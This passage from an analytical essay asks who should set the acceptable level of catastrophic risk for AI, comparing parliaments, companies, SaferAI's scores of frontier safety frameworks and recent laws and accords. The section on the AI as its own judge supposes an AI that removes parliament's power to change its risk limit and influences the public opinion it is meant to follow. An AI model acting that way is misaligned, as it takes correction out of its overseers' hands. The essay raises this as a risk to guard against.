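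A body that both estimates the risk and applies the level can change the level without admitting it. Suppose the limit for one project is one in a million per year, and the medical programme's risk is 1.1 in a million once the chance of a flawed safety report is included. An official who wants the research to go ahead can bring the estimate under the limit by leaving out that chance. Koessler and colleagues propose that a limit should inform decisions about AI but not determine them, at least until estimates become more reliable. A company that crossed the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, which could have a veto. This is sensible when the estimates are poor, but anyone who may override the limit in particular cases is partly setting it.

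An elected body should make any later change to the level, with more safeguards than an ordinary law has, because public opinion about these dangers can change a lot in a year or two. The level should arguably be harder to raise than to lower. A later parliament can reverse a mistaken reduction, but a mistaken increase might allow a catastrophe that leaves no parliament to reverse it. However, if people had decided to permit the medical programme, waiting a year for the decision to take effect would mean a net loss of 200 expected lives among people alive today.

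### The AI as its own judge

The best argument for letting the AI set the level is that the right level depends on what each reduction in risk costs, and the AI would know more about this than any parliament. In Jones's model, for example, the optimal level of remaining risk was higher when less of the danger could be removed. A parliament that fixed a level before it knew how much could be removed would probably demand too much safety or too little. The AI could also revise the level whenever a new technology made protection cheaper.

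An AI responsible for everything could also be more consistent. If British lorries and Swiss tunnels both operated right at their risk limits, moving some effort from the tunnels to the lorries would probably save lives at no extra cost. The AI would look for such trades, which separate agencies have little reason to make.

These are good reasons to let the AI do the calculation, but the calculation requires more than empirical facts. Even if every probability were known, the verdict on the medical programme would depend on k and F. If moral facts exist, a very capable AI might discover those too, but people would have no independent way to check its conclusions and would have to live under them whether or not they were right.

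People could instead choose k and F and let the AI work out what follows. With a k of 1.1 and an F of 1, a probability p of extinction counts as a loss of p × 1.1 × 9 billion lives. The medical programme otherwise gains 1,000 lives a year, so the AI would permit it up to a risk of

1,000 ÷ 9.9 billion ≈ 1 in 9.9 million per year

The AI could repeat this for every activity and update the results as costs changed. This keeps most of the benefit of the AI's better knowledge while leaving questions of value to people. They would still need to cap the total, since the test applies to each programme separately.

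If k and F come from the public, the AI could influence the answers it is supposed to follow. If a short reminder can shift opinion as much as it did in the study by Schubert and colleagues, an AI that talks to billions of people every day could have a much larger effect without lying. Another body could write the questions, and researchers could compare the answers with those of people who had never discussed the subject with the AI, though this comparison would become impossible once everyone had discussed it.

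An AI that set the level might also have a reason to stop people from correcting it. Suppose the AI allows human activities to add an existential risk of one in a million per year, and thinks there is a 1% chance that some future parliament will raise this limit to 1 in 10,000 per year for a century. The higher limit would bring a risk of about 1% over that century. A 1% chance of a 1% risk is 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. By the AI's own calculation, parliament's power to change the limit would account for all the risk it allows, and the AI could make room for other activities by taking that power away.

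To prevent this, the designers would have to keep lawful changes to the level out of the calculation, so that the AI never treats them as a danger to be removed. The safeguards in Goertzel's AI Nanny would not be enough. It would be inhibited from defying a large majority, but not obliged to change the level when a large majority wanted it changed. It would also have 200 years to hand over control, so a mistaken level could last that long.

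People can make irreversible mistakes too, and a greedy or badly informed majority might vote for a level of risk that leads to extinction. This is a serious reason to give the AI some role in changing the level. It could publish its objections and delay an increase for a fixed period, after which people would decide. A permanent veto would make the AI the final authority on the level, with all the problems described above.

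### Who decides when nobody has the job

AI companies already accept some risk of catastrophe on other people's behalf. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a system and thereby accepts a 0.01% increase in the chance that somebody uses it to acquire a biological weapon. The company accepts that risk by releasing the system, even if it never discusses the figure.

Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon, at which the company must take further safety measures. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds because abilities are much easier to test than probabilities.

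Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack killing 1,000 people. Its analysts conclude that a model able to coach a novice through making a pathogen would bring that chance to 1 in 2,000. The ability to coach a novice then becomes the capability threshold, and safeguards must cut the risk at least fivefold before release. Without the 1 in 10,000 limit, the company could still identify the ability and add safeguards, but nobody could say whether the safeguards were strong enough.

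Most developers have done roughly that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the organisation SaferAI, scored the published safety policies of 12 companies. No company stated what probability it would accept for a given severity of harm. The table gives the limits four of the companies described at the time and their scores for setting a tolerance.

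| Developer | Harm it wanted to prevent | Accepted probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | listed outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud | not stated | 22% |
| OpenAI | thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | not stated | 16% |
| xAI | over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | not stated | 13% |
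| Google DeepMind | "severe harm", without a definition | not stated | below 10% |

None of the 12 companies documented how it chose its risk tolerance, and nearly all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input. Google DeepMind scored 10% for referring to research and to information from industry forums. Yet in the SARA survey, ordinary Australians were willing to answer questions about how much catastrophic risk to accept.

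SaferAI judged only published documents, so some companies may do more in private. Its criteria also come from a risk management framework that several of the same researchers helped write, which may explain some of the low marks. But the probabilities would still be missing under a different marking scheme. A better defence for the companies is that the estimates are weak. A precise limit is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model exceeds it, and Koessler and colleagues concede that it would give companies a reason to produce artificially low figures. This is a reason not to apply such a limit mechanically, but a company could still state what it was aiming for.

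Some companies also measured their own risk against their competitors'. Under the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without them, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. Every company could reason this way correctly, and the total risk would still have no limit. A company that sets its own limit can also usually change it. During the assessment, Anthropic released a new version of its policy and moved away from promises to pause unilaterally.

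Legislators have so far done more to make companies write down their policies than to decide what those policies should permit. In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires it to give regulators a safety framework meeting specified criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Neither the code nor the California law sets an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation in California. The fines may encourage vague promises, because a company that promised to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 would give prosecutors a definite commitment to test.

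In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that they agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. None of these sets a maximum level of risk. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as intended, but cannot judge whether the remaining risk is low enough unless someone has decided how low it must be. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight.

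Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Under rules like these, the developer of a protective AI would have to describe its safety policy but could choose the level of risk the AI tolerates. The developer might make that choice without noticing, since a system built to maximise an expected score has a k of 1 by default.

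### A checklist for any proposed assignment

1. Who holds each of the four tasks? Any task without a holder will probably fall to whoever builds or runs the AI.
2. Is the level a number, with a stated period and a cap on all activities together?
3. Did somebody fix the level before seeing the estimates for the cases it will decide?
4. Who checks the estimates, and would they lose anything by reporting a higher risk?
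5. Have the people who would bear the risk had a hearing, and those who would die without the activity? Who speaks for people not yet born?
6. If the public chooses the level or the values behind it, who writes the questions, and how much can the AI influence the answers?
7. Can people still change the level when the AI advises against it?
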